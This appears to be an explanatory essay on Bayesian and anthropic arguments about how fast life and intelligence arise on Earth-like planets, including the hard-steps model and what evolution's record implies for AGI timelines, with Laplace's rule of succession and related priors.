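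Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long evolution takes, and their Bayes factor depended heavily on the guess. Kipping replied in 2020 with a model that treats that time as a second unknown. It has one wait from a habitable Earth to the first life and another from the first life to beings who can study the question. Each wait has its own constant hazard, and together they must fit within T, the 5.3 billion years for which Earth can support complex life.

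Kipping avoided choosing a prior by comparing only extreme cases, in which the hazards for life and intelligence are each either very high or very low. Intelligence took four billion years to arise, which doesn't fit a very high hazard. In the two remaining cases, intelligence arises slowly and life arises either fast or slowly.

Suppose fossils show that life existed by time t. The minimum odds between the two cases can then be worked out with a little geometry:

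- If life is fast and intelligence slow, life begins almost at once, and intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time within T. We know how long intelligence took only to within t, because we don't know exactly when life began. The chance that this wait falls in the observed range is therefore t/T.
- If both are slow, every pair of waits that fits within T is equally likely. On a graph with one wait on each axis, these pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2. The observed waits fall in a square with an area of t², so their probability is 2t²/T².

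Dividing the first probability by the second gives odds of T/(2t) in favour of a fast origin. The factor of 2 arises because we can only find ourselves on a planet that produced observers. If both steps are slow, a late start for life leaves little time for intelligence, so observers appear mostly on planets where life began early. This makes an early start about twice as probable as it would be if life were equally likely to begin at any time.

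Kipping showed that a higher hazard for intelligence only increases the odds, so T/(2t) is a minimum. Averaging over this unknown hazard raises the odds only slightly, from 8.7:1 to about 9.6:1.

These odds depend on when life first appeared, and the estimated date is now earlier. The first and third rows below come from the 2020 paper, and the other two come from Kipping (2025), *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. All four assume that Earth became habitable about 4.4 billion years ago, when its oceans formed.

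| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Time after the oceans formed | Minimum odds for a fast origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.47 | 940 million years | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered microbial structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 700 million years | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in zircon crystals | 4.1 | 300 million years | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic dating of the last common ancestor | 4.2 | 200 million years | 13 to 1 |

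The last row depends on a 2024 study that estimated the age of LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of everything alive today. The estimate is based on differences between genes that had duplicated before LUCA lived, with fossils used to calibrate the rate of genetic change. Life must have begun before LUCA, so LUCA's date is the latest possible date for abiogenesis.

The odds of 13 to 1 were the first to exceed 10 to 1, the conventional threshold for strong evidence. Kipping tested how far they would fall under other assumptions. Varying Earth's remaining habitable time never lowered them below 11.3 to 1. They could fall to 10.0 to 1 if an unknown civilisation had already existed 535 million years ago, and to 9.0 to 1 if life began on Mars and travelled to Earth.

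All these tests use the central estimate of LUCA's age. The uncertainty in that age alone gives the odds a 68% interval of about 9.9:1 to 18.4:1, so they may be slightly below the threshold. Kipping also warns that this estimate is recent and may not survive further scrutiny.

### What odds of 13 to 1 mean

To judge how probable the two extremes are relative to each other, we need prior odds as well as the Bayes factor. Someone who thought beforehand that a slow origin was 99 times as probable as a fast one should now consider it about 7.6 times as probable. People with different priors get the same Bayes factor from Kipping's method, but they can still disagree about which extreme is more probable.

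The comparison also omits all rates between the extremes. The table below compares several rates with one approaching zero, using the LUCA date and Kipping's two-step model with a low hazard for intelligence.

| Rate of abiogenesis per billion years | Share of Earth-like planets with life within 5.3 billion years | Odds over a vanishing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 3.0 to 1 |
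| 10 | over 99.9% | 11.5 to 1 |
| Very high | 100% | 13 to 1 |

The evidence barely distinguishes a rate at which life arises on 41% of Earth-like planets, which most people would call common, from one at which almost no planet ever has life. If life typically takes a billion years to appear, nearly every such planet will have it, but the evidence favours that rate over the near-zero one by only 3 to 1. The figure of 13 to 1 therefore supports the claim that life arises quickly, which is stronger than the claim that life is common.

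Once we use a prior, the full range of rates matters. If we take a log-uniform prior from 10^−22 to 1,000 per billion years, the widest range that Spiegel and Turner considered, the probability that the rate is below one per billion years is still about 41% after we update on the LUCA date.

The minimum also depends on treating the path from the first cells to intelligence as a single step. Flambaum's *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth..."*, an early reply to the lottery argument, proposed that evolution from simple life to humans involved about ten crucial steps. If several slow steps must fit into the available time, the first has to come early to leave room for the others. Extending the geometrical argument to ten slow steps after the origin of life lowers the minimum odds from T/(2t) to T/(11t), which is only 2.4 to 1 with the LUCA date. The number of steps is speculative,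 but 13 to 1 is a minimum only within a model with one later step.

Finally, the odds concern what would happen if Earth's history ran again from the same starting conditions. Kipping notes that those conditions might be very rare, in which case life could begin quickly on planets like Earth and still be scarce in the universe.

### Whether our existence is evidence

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, accepts that an early start can't by itself show that life arises easily, because observers need time to evolve. He argues instead that the existence of life on Earth is evidence that life arises easily, no matter when it began.

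The usual view, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, is that life's existence on Earth can't tell us whether abiogenesis is easy or hard. People will find themselves on a planet with life in either case, so the observation has a probability of one under both hypotheses. Whitmire replies that the same reasoning would make any known fact useless as evidence. If a coin has landed heads three times, the result is now certain, but we still judge whether the coin is fair by asking how probable three heads were before the tosses. We should likewise ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

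Whitmire argues that the time abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Timescales with unrelated causes are unlikely to be similar. For example, only 38 of about 3,000 known radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of one year. Abiogenesis should therefore typically take either much less time than a planet stays habitable or much more. If it takes much less, life on Earth was almost certain, and if it takes much more, the chance was below one in ten. The Bayes factor for easy abiogenesis is therefore more than 10, which with equal priors gives it a probability of about 91% or higher.

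The figure of 10 comes from counting a wait as "much longer" if it is at least ten times the habitable period. If the alternative were a wait a million times the habitable period, the Bayes factor would be about a million. By this reasoning, our existence is overwhelming evidence against hypotheses on which life is extremely rare.

Whether the reasoning is sound depends on how we came to consider Earth. In the coin example, someone chose the coin before knowing how it would land, but nobody chose Earth before it had life. Whitmire treats Earth like the stork the club member listed in advance, whereas Carter treats it like the one the visitor found in the logbook.

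Whitmire's closest analogy is human conception. Suppose couples have an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and that half of them use it. Your existence is then good evidence that your parents weren't using contraception. This is correct because the world contains both kinds of couple, and nearly all children come from those not using contraception. But in the abiogenesis problem, every Earth-like planet is assumed to have the same rate, and the question is what that rate is. Whether it is high or low, all observers live on planets where life began.

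The analogy does work if the rate differs between planets. Most observers would then live on planets with high rates, just as most children have parents who weren't using contraception. Spiegel and Turner draw the less optimistic conclusion from this that the rate on Earth would probably be higher than on a typical habitable planet.

Brewer and colleagues examine a more formal version of the view that existence is evidence. They imagine a reasoner called Alice, who asks how probable it is that someone with her exact memories exists somewhere. This probability rises with the number of observers, so her existence favours theories in which life is abundant. Under log-uniform priors, Alice could sit in a prison cell all her life and still be 99.9% sure that more than one habitable planet in a thousand has life. Brewer and colleagues consider this absurd, so they multiply by a second probability,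 that of picking Alice from all existing observers, which falls as the number of observers rises. The two effects cancel, leaving the probability that at least one observer exists anywhere.

Not everyone would accept the second term. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence does favour theories with more observers, so supporters of that assumption would reach a conclusion closer to Whitmire's. A better date for the first life would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to reason from one's own existence.

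The conclusion depends heavily on how many planets we consider. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, accept Whitmire's argument but apply it to the whole observable universe rather than to Earth alone. If the expected number of communicating civilisations in the universe were below 0.051, the chance of at least one would be less than 5%, so they reject such low numbers at the 95% level. The corresponding lower limit on the expected number in our galaxy is less than one in a trillion. On this approach, our existence rules out only theories on which the universe would probably contain no communicating civilisations.

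### How the rival likelihoods fit together

Brewer's 2008 analysis used a window that ends at the present, while Kipping's ends when Earth stops being habitable. Brewer and colleagues reconcile the two in the way described for the stork, as different splits between background knowledge and data. If N is the number of habitable planets in the universe and "now" is the present age of the habitable Earth, their full likelihood is a product of three factors:

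| Factor | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−NλT) | Life arises on at least one planet |
| (1 − e^(−λ·now)) / (1 − e^(−λT)) | Life that arises within the window does so by now |
| λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λ·now)) | Life that arises by now does so at time t |

The 2008 analysis used only the third factor, a simplified version of Kipping's likelihood uses the second and third, and the new paper uses all three.

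Each version is correct if the prior contains whatever the likelihood leaves out. Suppose life began at 0.5 billion years, the present is at 4.5 billion and the window is 10 billion. The third factor alone then favours its best-fitting rate over a very low one by 3.3 to 1. Including the second factor raises the maximum ratio to 7.4 to 1.

The first factor is new to this dispute but barely changes the conclusion. It lowers the likelihood only for rates so small that the universe would probably contain no life. Brewer and colleagues assume a million habitable planets for illustration, in which case the factor matters only below about 10^−7 per billion years. Between that rate and about 0.1 per billion years, the full likelihood is almost flat.

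With a log-uniform prior and no floor, the full likelihood gives a 22% probability that fewer than one habitable planet in a thousand ever has life if the universe has a million habitable planets, and 60% if it has 10^20. More planets make life more likely to arise somewhere even at a very low rate, so the fact that it did arise is weaker evidence against such rates.

The derivation assumes that every planet with life produces the same number of observers, no matter when life began. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. If an early start leads to more observers, then a typical observer will see an early start even when life is rare, and the date is weaker evidence that life is common than their formula implies.

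### What a second origin would show

A second, independent case of life would be much more informative. Spiegel and Turner considered the effect of finding that life had also arisen on Mars within the half billion years when they assume it was possible there. If life arose at the same rate λ on both planets, the probability of this is 1 − e^(−0.5λ), which multiplies the likelihood for Earth.

This probability falls to zero as the rate does. The likelihood for Earth doesn't, because it is conditional on life having arisen here. People had to find themselves on a planet with life, but they could have searched Mars and found none.

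The next table compares the second origin with a much better date for the first. It shows the probability that the rate is below one per billion years, using Spiegel and Turner's formulas and log-uniform priors with a ceiling of 1,000 and three different floors. (Their own figure for the top left entry is the 12% given earlier, but direct integration of the formula gives 9%.)

| Evidence | Floor of 10^−3 | Floor of 10^−11 | Floor of 10^−22 |
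|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth within 200 million years | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Life on Earth within 10 million years | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Life on Earth within 200 million years, and a separate origin on Mars | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An extraordinary improvement in the date, from 200 million years to 10 million, would greatly reduce the probability of a low rate, but that probability would still rise as the floor falls. If a second origin of life were discovered on Mars, the floor would hardly matter, because very low rates would make such a discovery almost impossible.

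Earlier evidence of life also has diminishing returns, as Chen and Kipping found in simulations. If other evidence had already shown that the rate is at most 10 per billion years, moving the date earlier than about 30 million years after Earth became habitable would add almost no information. Such an early start would be unusual at any rate up to that limit, and an even earlier start would be less probable at all of those rates by about the same factor.

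Chen and Kipping found that a survey of planets around other stars would be the most direct way to measure the rate, because it can set both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose astronomers could reliably check twenty Earth-like planets, each habitable for five billion years. If they found no life, they could reject rates above 0.03 per billion years at the 5% level. If they found life on exactly one, the best-fitting rate would be about 0.01 per billion years, and much higher or lower rates would fit badly. By contrast, the date life began on Earth fits a rate of 0.01 per billion years about as well as one of 10^−20.

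The second origin has to be independent of the first. Impacts can throw rocks between Mars and Earth, so microbes on Mars might be related to those on Earth, and finding them would count for much less if they were. Life on a planet around another star would be more likely to be independent, as would a microbe on Earth that clearly did not descend from LUCA or any relative of it. Life would also have to arise at the same rate in each case as it did on the early Earth. That is a large assumption for Mars, which is smaller and colder than Earth and lost most of its surface water long ago.

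## The evolution of human intelligence

Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years, and plants have about 0.9 billion years left by the estimate used in the previous section. Human intelligence therefore arrived 83% of the way through a window of 5.3 billion years. By the midpoint rule, the constant hazard that best fits an arrival this late is zero.

Some physicists and astronomers infer from this history that intelligent life is extremely rare, while some AI researchers reason that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Both arguments depend on how hard it was for evolution to produce human intelligence, and we know of only one case in which it did.

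### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 Brandon Carter pointed out that evolution had taken about half of the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime to produce people. Mutation and natural selection set the pace of evolution, while nuclear fusion sets the lifetime of the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be similar.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) retraces Carter's reasoning about why intelligence took roughly as long to evolve on Earth as the Sun lasts. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than a star ages, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the similarity between the two times is a coincidence, which Carter thought implausible. He concluded that it usually takes far longer. In that case, intelligence evolves on very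 few planets. Where it does, it must appear before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, so the inhabitants will find that the two times are similar however long the typical wait is.

Whitmire's argument about the origin of life starts from the same premise as Carter's but reaches the opposite conclusion, because Whitmire, unlike Carter, counts our existence as evidence.

### Hard steps

A single improbable event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, so it would come in the last 17% about one time in six. A late arrival is therefore not very surprising for a single event, but a chain of improbable events fits it better. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, calls a step hard if it would happen sooner or later given unlimited time, but is unlikely in the time available. For example, rolling two sixes in a row is easy in hundreds of throws of a die, but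 it counts as a hard step in a dozen throws, where the chance is only about 24%.

Suppose that n steps must happen in a fixed order, and that each has an average wait far longer than the window. The chance that an event with hazard λ falls within a much shorter time t is about λt. For n independent events we multiply these chances, and then divide by n! because only one of the n! possible orders is the right one. The chance of finishing by time t is therefore about λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ/n!. To consider only the planets that finish within the window T, we divide by the same expression with T in place of t:

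P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The hazards cancel, so the average timing on successful planets is the same whether a step typically takes a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion. On those planets, a chain of n steps finishes on average n/(n+1) of the way through the window, which is halfway for one step, two thirds for two and five sixths for five. On average, the steps are evenly spaced, with step r at r/(n+1) of the window, and the time left after the last step is as long as the gap between two steps.

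*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who illustrates this with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In successful runs, the two easiest locks still take noticeably less time than the others, but the other three all take about equally long. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful run. The timing of a success can therefore help count the hard steps, but it can't show how hard any of them was.

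### Counting the steps

Setting n/(n+1) equal to 4.4/5.3 gives n = 4.4/0.9, or about 4.9. The estimated number of steps is the time elapsed divided by the time remaining, so it depends heavily on how long Earth will stay habitable.

Carter first assumed that Earth would last until the Sun ran out of hydrogen, about five billion years from now, and proposed one or two hard steps. Climate models then shortened this estimate, because as the Sun brightens, rocks weather faster and remove carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) trace the estimate of 0.9 billion years to a 1992 model by Caldeira and Kasting, who assumed that the hardiest plants need 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide. An earlier calculation by Lovelock and Whitfield had given only 0.1 billion years. Carter raised his estimate to between four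 and eight steps on the assumption that about a billion years remained.

More recent studies have again raised estimates of how long the biosphere will last. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that weathering depends only weakly on temperature, so plants would survive until heat kills them. They note that a longer future implies fewer hard steps. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model instead of the simple ones in earlier studies, and found a longer future even when carbon dioxide falls as fast as Caldeira and Kasting supposed.

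| Estimate | What ends the window | Billions of years left | Implied number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | Most plants lack carbon dioxide | 0.1 | 44 |
| Carter, 1983 | The Sun runs out of hydrogen | 5 | 0.9 |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | The hardiest plants lack carbon dioxide | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Graham and colleagues | Heat | 1.6 to 1.86 | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, conventional limit of 10 parts per million | The hardiest plants lack carbon dioxide | 1.35 | 3.3 |
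| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, limit of 1 part per million | The hardiest plants lack carbon dioxide | 1.84 | 2.4 |

Doubling the habitable future from 0.9 to 1.8 billion years thus cuts the estimate from about five steps to between two and three.

Even if we knew the length of the window exactly, we could infer little about the number of steps, n, from one arrival date. The likelihood of an arrival at time t in a window of length T is n(t/T)ⁿ⁻¹/T. With 0.9 billion years left, five steps fit best, but only 2.4 times as well as one step. With 1.8 billion years left, three steps fit 1.5 times as well as one. In the shorter window, an arrival as early as ours would happen 5% of the time with sixteen steps, so a test at the usual 5% level would not reject any number from one to sixteen.

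The dates of earlier steps seem to offer more evidence. Mills and colleagues identified five popular candidates in the proposals they surveyed: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells (complex cells with a nucleus), animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues grant that this spacing appears to support the model.

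The even spacing of the candidates supports the model less than it seems to, because the model predicts even spacing only on average. In any one history, the gaps should be uneven. Under the model, the longest of four gaps would be no more than three times the shortest only about one time in ten. The candidates are therefore spaced more evenly than we should expect even if the model is right, probably partly because some proponents used even spacing as one of their tests for choosing candidates.

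### From the number of steps to their rates

Carter's formula assumes that the steps are hard. To ask whether they are, we have to estimate the hazards themselves.

Kipping used the joint model of life and intelligence from the previous section to compare a very low hazard for intelligence with a mixture of all possible hazards, weighted by the prior. The Bayes factors were between 1.4 and 1.6 in favour of the very low hazard, which is the source of the "3:2 betting odds" that intelligence is rare. But the mixture also includes low hazards, so these are not the odds of intelligence being rare rather than common.

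Comparing two hazards directly also gives only weak evidence. If we treat the whole path to intelligence as one wait, a hazard near zero fits the arrival date only about four times as well as a hazard at which 95% of Earth-like planets would produce intelligence within 5.3 billion years.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reached a much stronger conclusion. They fixed the number of steps, n, and estimated how long each takes on average. Their likelihood extends the truncated likelihood for the stork to a chain of steps. It multiplies the densities λe^(−λt) of the separate waits and divides by the probability that the whole chain finishes before Earth becomes uninhabitable at time T. As all the hazards shrink towards zero, the likelihood tends to n!/Tⁿ rather than zero, so the dates can't exclude even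 extremely long average waits.

For each step, they used a log-uniform prior on the average wait, ranging from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁰ billion years. They assumed a window of 5.2 billion years, with life beginning after 0.4 billion years, eukaryotes after 2.4 billion, sexual reproduction after 3 billion and intelligence after 4.2 billion. The table shows how much these dates lower the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of completing all the steps.

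| Steps in the chain | Probability before the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

With all four steps, there is an 89% probability that the chance of success is below one in 10²⁴. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars.

Each step took hundreds of millions of years, which rules out all the very short waits that the prior allowed. The remaining waits range from roughly the observed one up to the prior's ceiling of ten billion billion years, and the likelihood is flat over most of that range. The posterior therefore depends on where the ceiling is set, just as the lower bound for the stork depended on the floor.

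Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and ask how low the ceiling would have to be to reverse their result. To give a 50% probability that the chance of success is above 10%, the prior would have to exclude average waits longer than about 16 billion years with two steps, 6 billion with three and 4 billion with four. They consider such ceilings unreasonable. If a step requires N independent features to come together by chance, each extra feature doubles the wait, and 33 extra features lengthen it almost ten billion times. This is a good reason not to exclude very long waits, but a poor one for giving them most of the weight, since nobody knows whether any of the steps works like that. If the hazard of each step was constant, the dates show that none of the steps is usually quick. The claim that they are extremely improbable is mostly an assumption about chemistry and genetics.

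### When the Earth was not ready

Mills and colleagues reject the assumption of a constant hazard. They argue that humans evolved late because Earth could not have supported them for most of its history, and that the long delays can be explained without improbable steps.

Their main example is oxygen. Researchers estimate from the highest permanent settlements that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere first reached this level reliably about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for humans for only about the last 9% of its history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. Eukaryotes and animals need much less, but probably more than the air contained before about 2.2 billion years ago. The hazard of each step would then have been zero for a long time before it became positive.

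They also question whether the steps were unique, which matters because biologists tend to treat an innovation as improbable if it happened only once. Other instances may have died out without trace. The ancestor of algae and land plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would recognise their fossils as a second case. The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from doing so by occupying the niche, as humans may have done to other hominins.

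The estimate depends on when the clock starts. If the wait for intelligence began 400 million years ago and 900 million years remain, intelligence arrived 31% of the way through a window of 1.3 billion years. Because this is in the first half of the window, the best-fitting hazard rises from zero to about two per billion years, which would give a 93% chance of intelligence evolving within the window.

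But that hazard fits only 1.3 times as well as one close to zero. An environmental delay therefore removes the evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve without adding much evidence that it is easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar idea, in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. Fast rates gained support, but under the study's wide prior, more than 60% of the posterior probability still lay on chances of success below one in a trillion.

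The long delay was predictable if geology set the timing of oxygen's rise, but not if oxygen rose only because of a lucky step in evolution, since the delay would then still depend on an improbable event. Carter took the latter view, suggesting that sexual reproduction led to more varied organisms whose buried remains kept carbon out of the air and let oxygen build up. Mills and colleagues reply that in models of the planet's chemistry, oxygen eventually rises once photosynthesis has evolved. They do not claim to have disproved hard steps, and they accept that an improbable rise of oxygen would itself be a hard step, though a geological one. The two views predict different things about other planets. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old, Earth-like worlds.

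Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, have since defended a shorter list of hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. The genetic code specifies the machinery that reads it and is useless without that machinery, so the two have to emerge together. They propose that language posed a similar problem. This is a reason to expect these steps to be hard, but they present it as a conjecture and do not estimate how long either step should take.

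Two hard steps would fit the longer estimates of Earth's future. On average, the second step would finish two thirds of the way through the window, and language arrived 4.4 billion years into a window of 6.2 billion, or 71% of the way through. But the genetic code arose surprisingly early. If both steps were hard, the code should have been equally likely to arise at any time in the 4.4 billion years before language. All known life shares the code, so it is at least as old as LUCA. Using the early date for LUCA given in the previous section, the chance of the code arising that early is about one in 22.

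### What evolution's success says about building intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom examine an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec that human-level AI is feasible. Chalmers and Moravec reason that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it can't be very hard for evolution. It should therefore not be extremely hard for engineers, who will probably succeed before long.

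Everyone who asks whether human-level intelligence is hard to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved. This would be true whether it evolves on most planets with life (the easy hypothesis) or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ (the hard one). The fact that evolution produced it here therefore does not show that it was easy to produce. The same selection effect applies to the origin of life.

Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to compare two views of what our existence shows. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all the people created. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is, so you should be about 99% sure of heads. The self-indication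 assumption adds that you should favor hypotheses with more observers. This gives tails a hundredfold advantage at the start, which your room number cancels, leaving even odds.

Self-indication favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm any biological evidence that its evolution is hard. The preference has a limit, because if intelligence evolved very quickly, few observers would find that it took 4.5 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found that self-indication reverses their result. But anyone who accepts self-indication and thinks there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers must be certain that it does, and many people take this as a reason to reject the assumption. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the class, the bare fact that we evolved favours neither hypothesis,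 so we have to look at the details of the record.

Some abilities evolved more than once, and our existence does not require these repeats, just as it does not require a second origin of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants developed memory, complex learning and tool use on separate branches. This is evidence that it was not extraordinarily hard for fairly clever animals to evolve from animals with simple nervous systems.

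The evidence doesn't cover the earliest or latest steps toward human intelligence. The shared ancestor already had neurons, and possibly some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Either could have required great luck. Only humans have gone from the level of a crow to that of a human, but that may mean little, because the first species to do so may prevent others from following. An octopus brain may also work in a way that cannot be scaled up to human abilities.

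Shulman and Bostrom infer from the spacing of hard steps that at most one is likely to have happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other four should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those four fell within the last six million years is about 0.5%. The human brain is therefore unlikely to be the product of a long series of lucky accidents since that split.

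Human intelligence could still be the product of a hard step. As with the locks, we can't tell from the timing how hard that step was, and it could have been arbitrarily improbable. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom describe another kind of difficulty that timing would not reveal. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but most early designs can never lead to human-level intelligence and keep better designs from emerging. Nearly all planets would then fail to produce such intelligence, but the dates on the few that succeeded would not be unusual.

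### What carries over to engineering

The hazard rate for the evolution of human intelligence does not apply to AI development. It is a rate per billion years of mutation and selection in Earth's populations, and engineers work at a different pace and search differently. AI research also has no equivalent of the end of Earth's habitable period, which Carter used to infer the number of steps.

Most of the proposed hard steps are also irrelevant to building an intelligent machine. Engineers can run it on electricity, and do not have to reinvent photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell or sex. If intelligent life is rare because one of these steps is improbable, that does not suggest intelligence is hard to build. The relevant steps are those in the design of brains. Clever animals evolved repeatedly and few of the proposed hard steps are recent, which is mild evidence that designing a brain is not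 very hard. The existence of brains also shows that matter can be arranged to think, however lucky evolution was.

The selection effect matters most for plans to develop AI by simulating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10¹⁶. Selecting only for intelligence could reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but nobody knew whether by five, ten or twenty-five. These figures cover one planet's history. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a faithful rerun would need about a million attempts, and therefore about a million times as much computation.

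Designers who use other methods need not repeat evolution's search. They can study working brains and learn from what people have written, neither of which was available to evolution. The argument needs a separate premise about how much this helps, and Shulman and Bostrom stress that support for that premise has to come from outside evolutionary history. Evolution's four billion years therefore cannot be used to estimate how long engineers should take.

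## Human-level AI since 1956

Engineers have been trying to build human-level AI for about seventy years, and there is no agreed date of success. The wait is censored, meaning we know only that it has lasted at least this long. After n years without success, the likelihood of a yearly hazard p is (1−p)^n, which is highest when p is zero and falls as p rises. Each year without success can therefore only lower an estimate of the hazard, and any reason to expect success must come from the prior.

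Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to work out what forecast such a record supports for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The record starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation that year and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson then asks what chance this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036, deliberately leaving out everything that AI systems have learned to do.

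### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on every day so far. The same method applies to a run of failures. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally credible. After n failures the posterior is proportional to (1−p)^n. The chance of success next year is the average of p over this posterior:

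∫p(1−p)^n dp / ∫(1−p)^n dp = [1/((n+1)(n+2))] / [1/(n+1)] = 1/(n+2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. With s successes in n trials, the answer becomes (s+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. It equals the fraction of successes after adding one success and one failure to the record.

By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year. Each further failure slightly raises the next year's chance of failure. Multiplying these chances over sixteen years gives 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 20%.

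Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule leaves that knowledge out, so only observed failures lower its forecast. A more sensible starting point would also have led to a lower forecast in 2020.

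The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. After 64 years the trial length hardly matters, since monthly trials also give a 20% chance by 2036.

### A rule without a unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, set out to remove the rule's dependence on the unit of time. They imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The seismologists disagree because their priors gave a quiet decade different chances, 50% for the first and 9% for the second.

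To avoid this, Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior on the rate λ that stays the same when we switch from years to months. Only the log-uniform prior without a floor does so. If S events occur in T years, the posterior is then proportional to λ^(S−1)e^(−λT), and the chance of no event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

For a single event, this is the forecast of the club member who had listed the stork in advance. But if there have been no events, the formula gives a 100% chance that none will ever come, because the posterior puts infinite weight on hazards near zero. For this case, Sevilla and Erdil go back to Laplace's rule and divide time into ever shorter trials, which gives 1/(1 + t/T). For consistency, they then add one imaginary success in every case, so the exponent becomes −(S+1). This is equivalent to a uniform prior on λ, which favours high hazards.

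For AGI in 2020, with T = 64 and t = 16, the rule gives an 80% chance of no arrival by 2036, the same as before. The rule solves the problem of units, but its estimate is just as optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule will perform poorly when people had good reason to expect a long wait and have not been watching for long.

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without assuming a constant hazard. He assumed that we observe something at no special moment, so the share of the total wait that has already passed is equally likely to be any fraction between zero and one. If t years have passed, the remaining wait is longer than s years only when that share is below t/(t+s), so the probability of a wait that long is also t/(t+s). In 2020 the argument would have given a 50% chance that AGI was between 21 and 192 years away. Sevilla and Erdil note that their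 imaginary success has the same effect as assuming that an observer is equally likely to look at any time.

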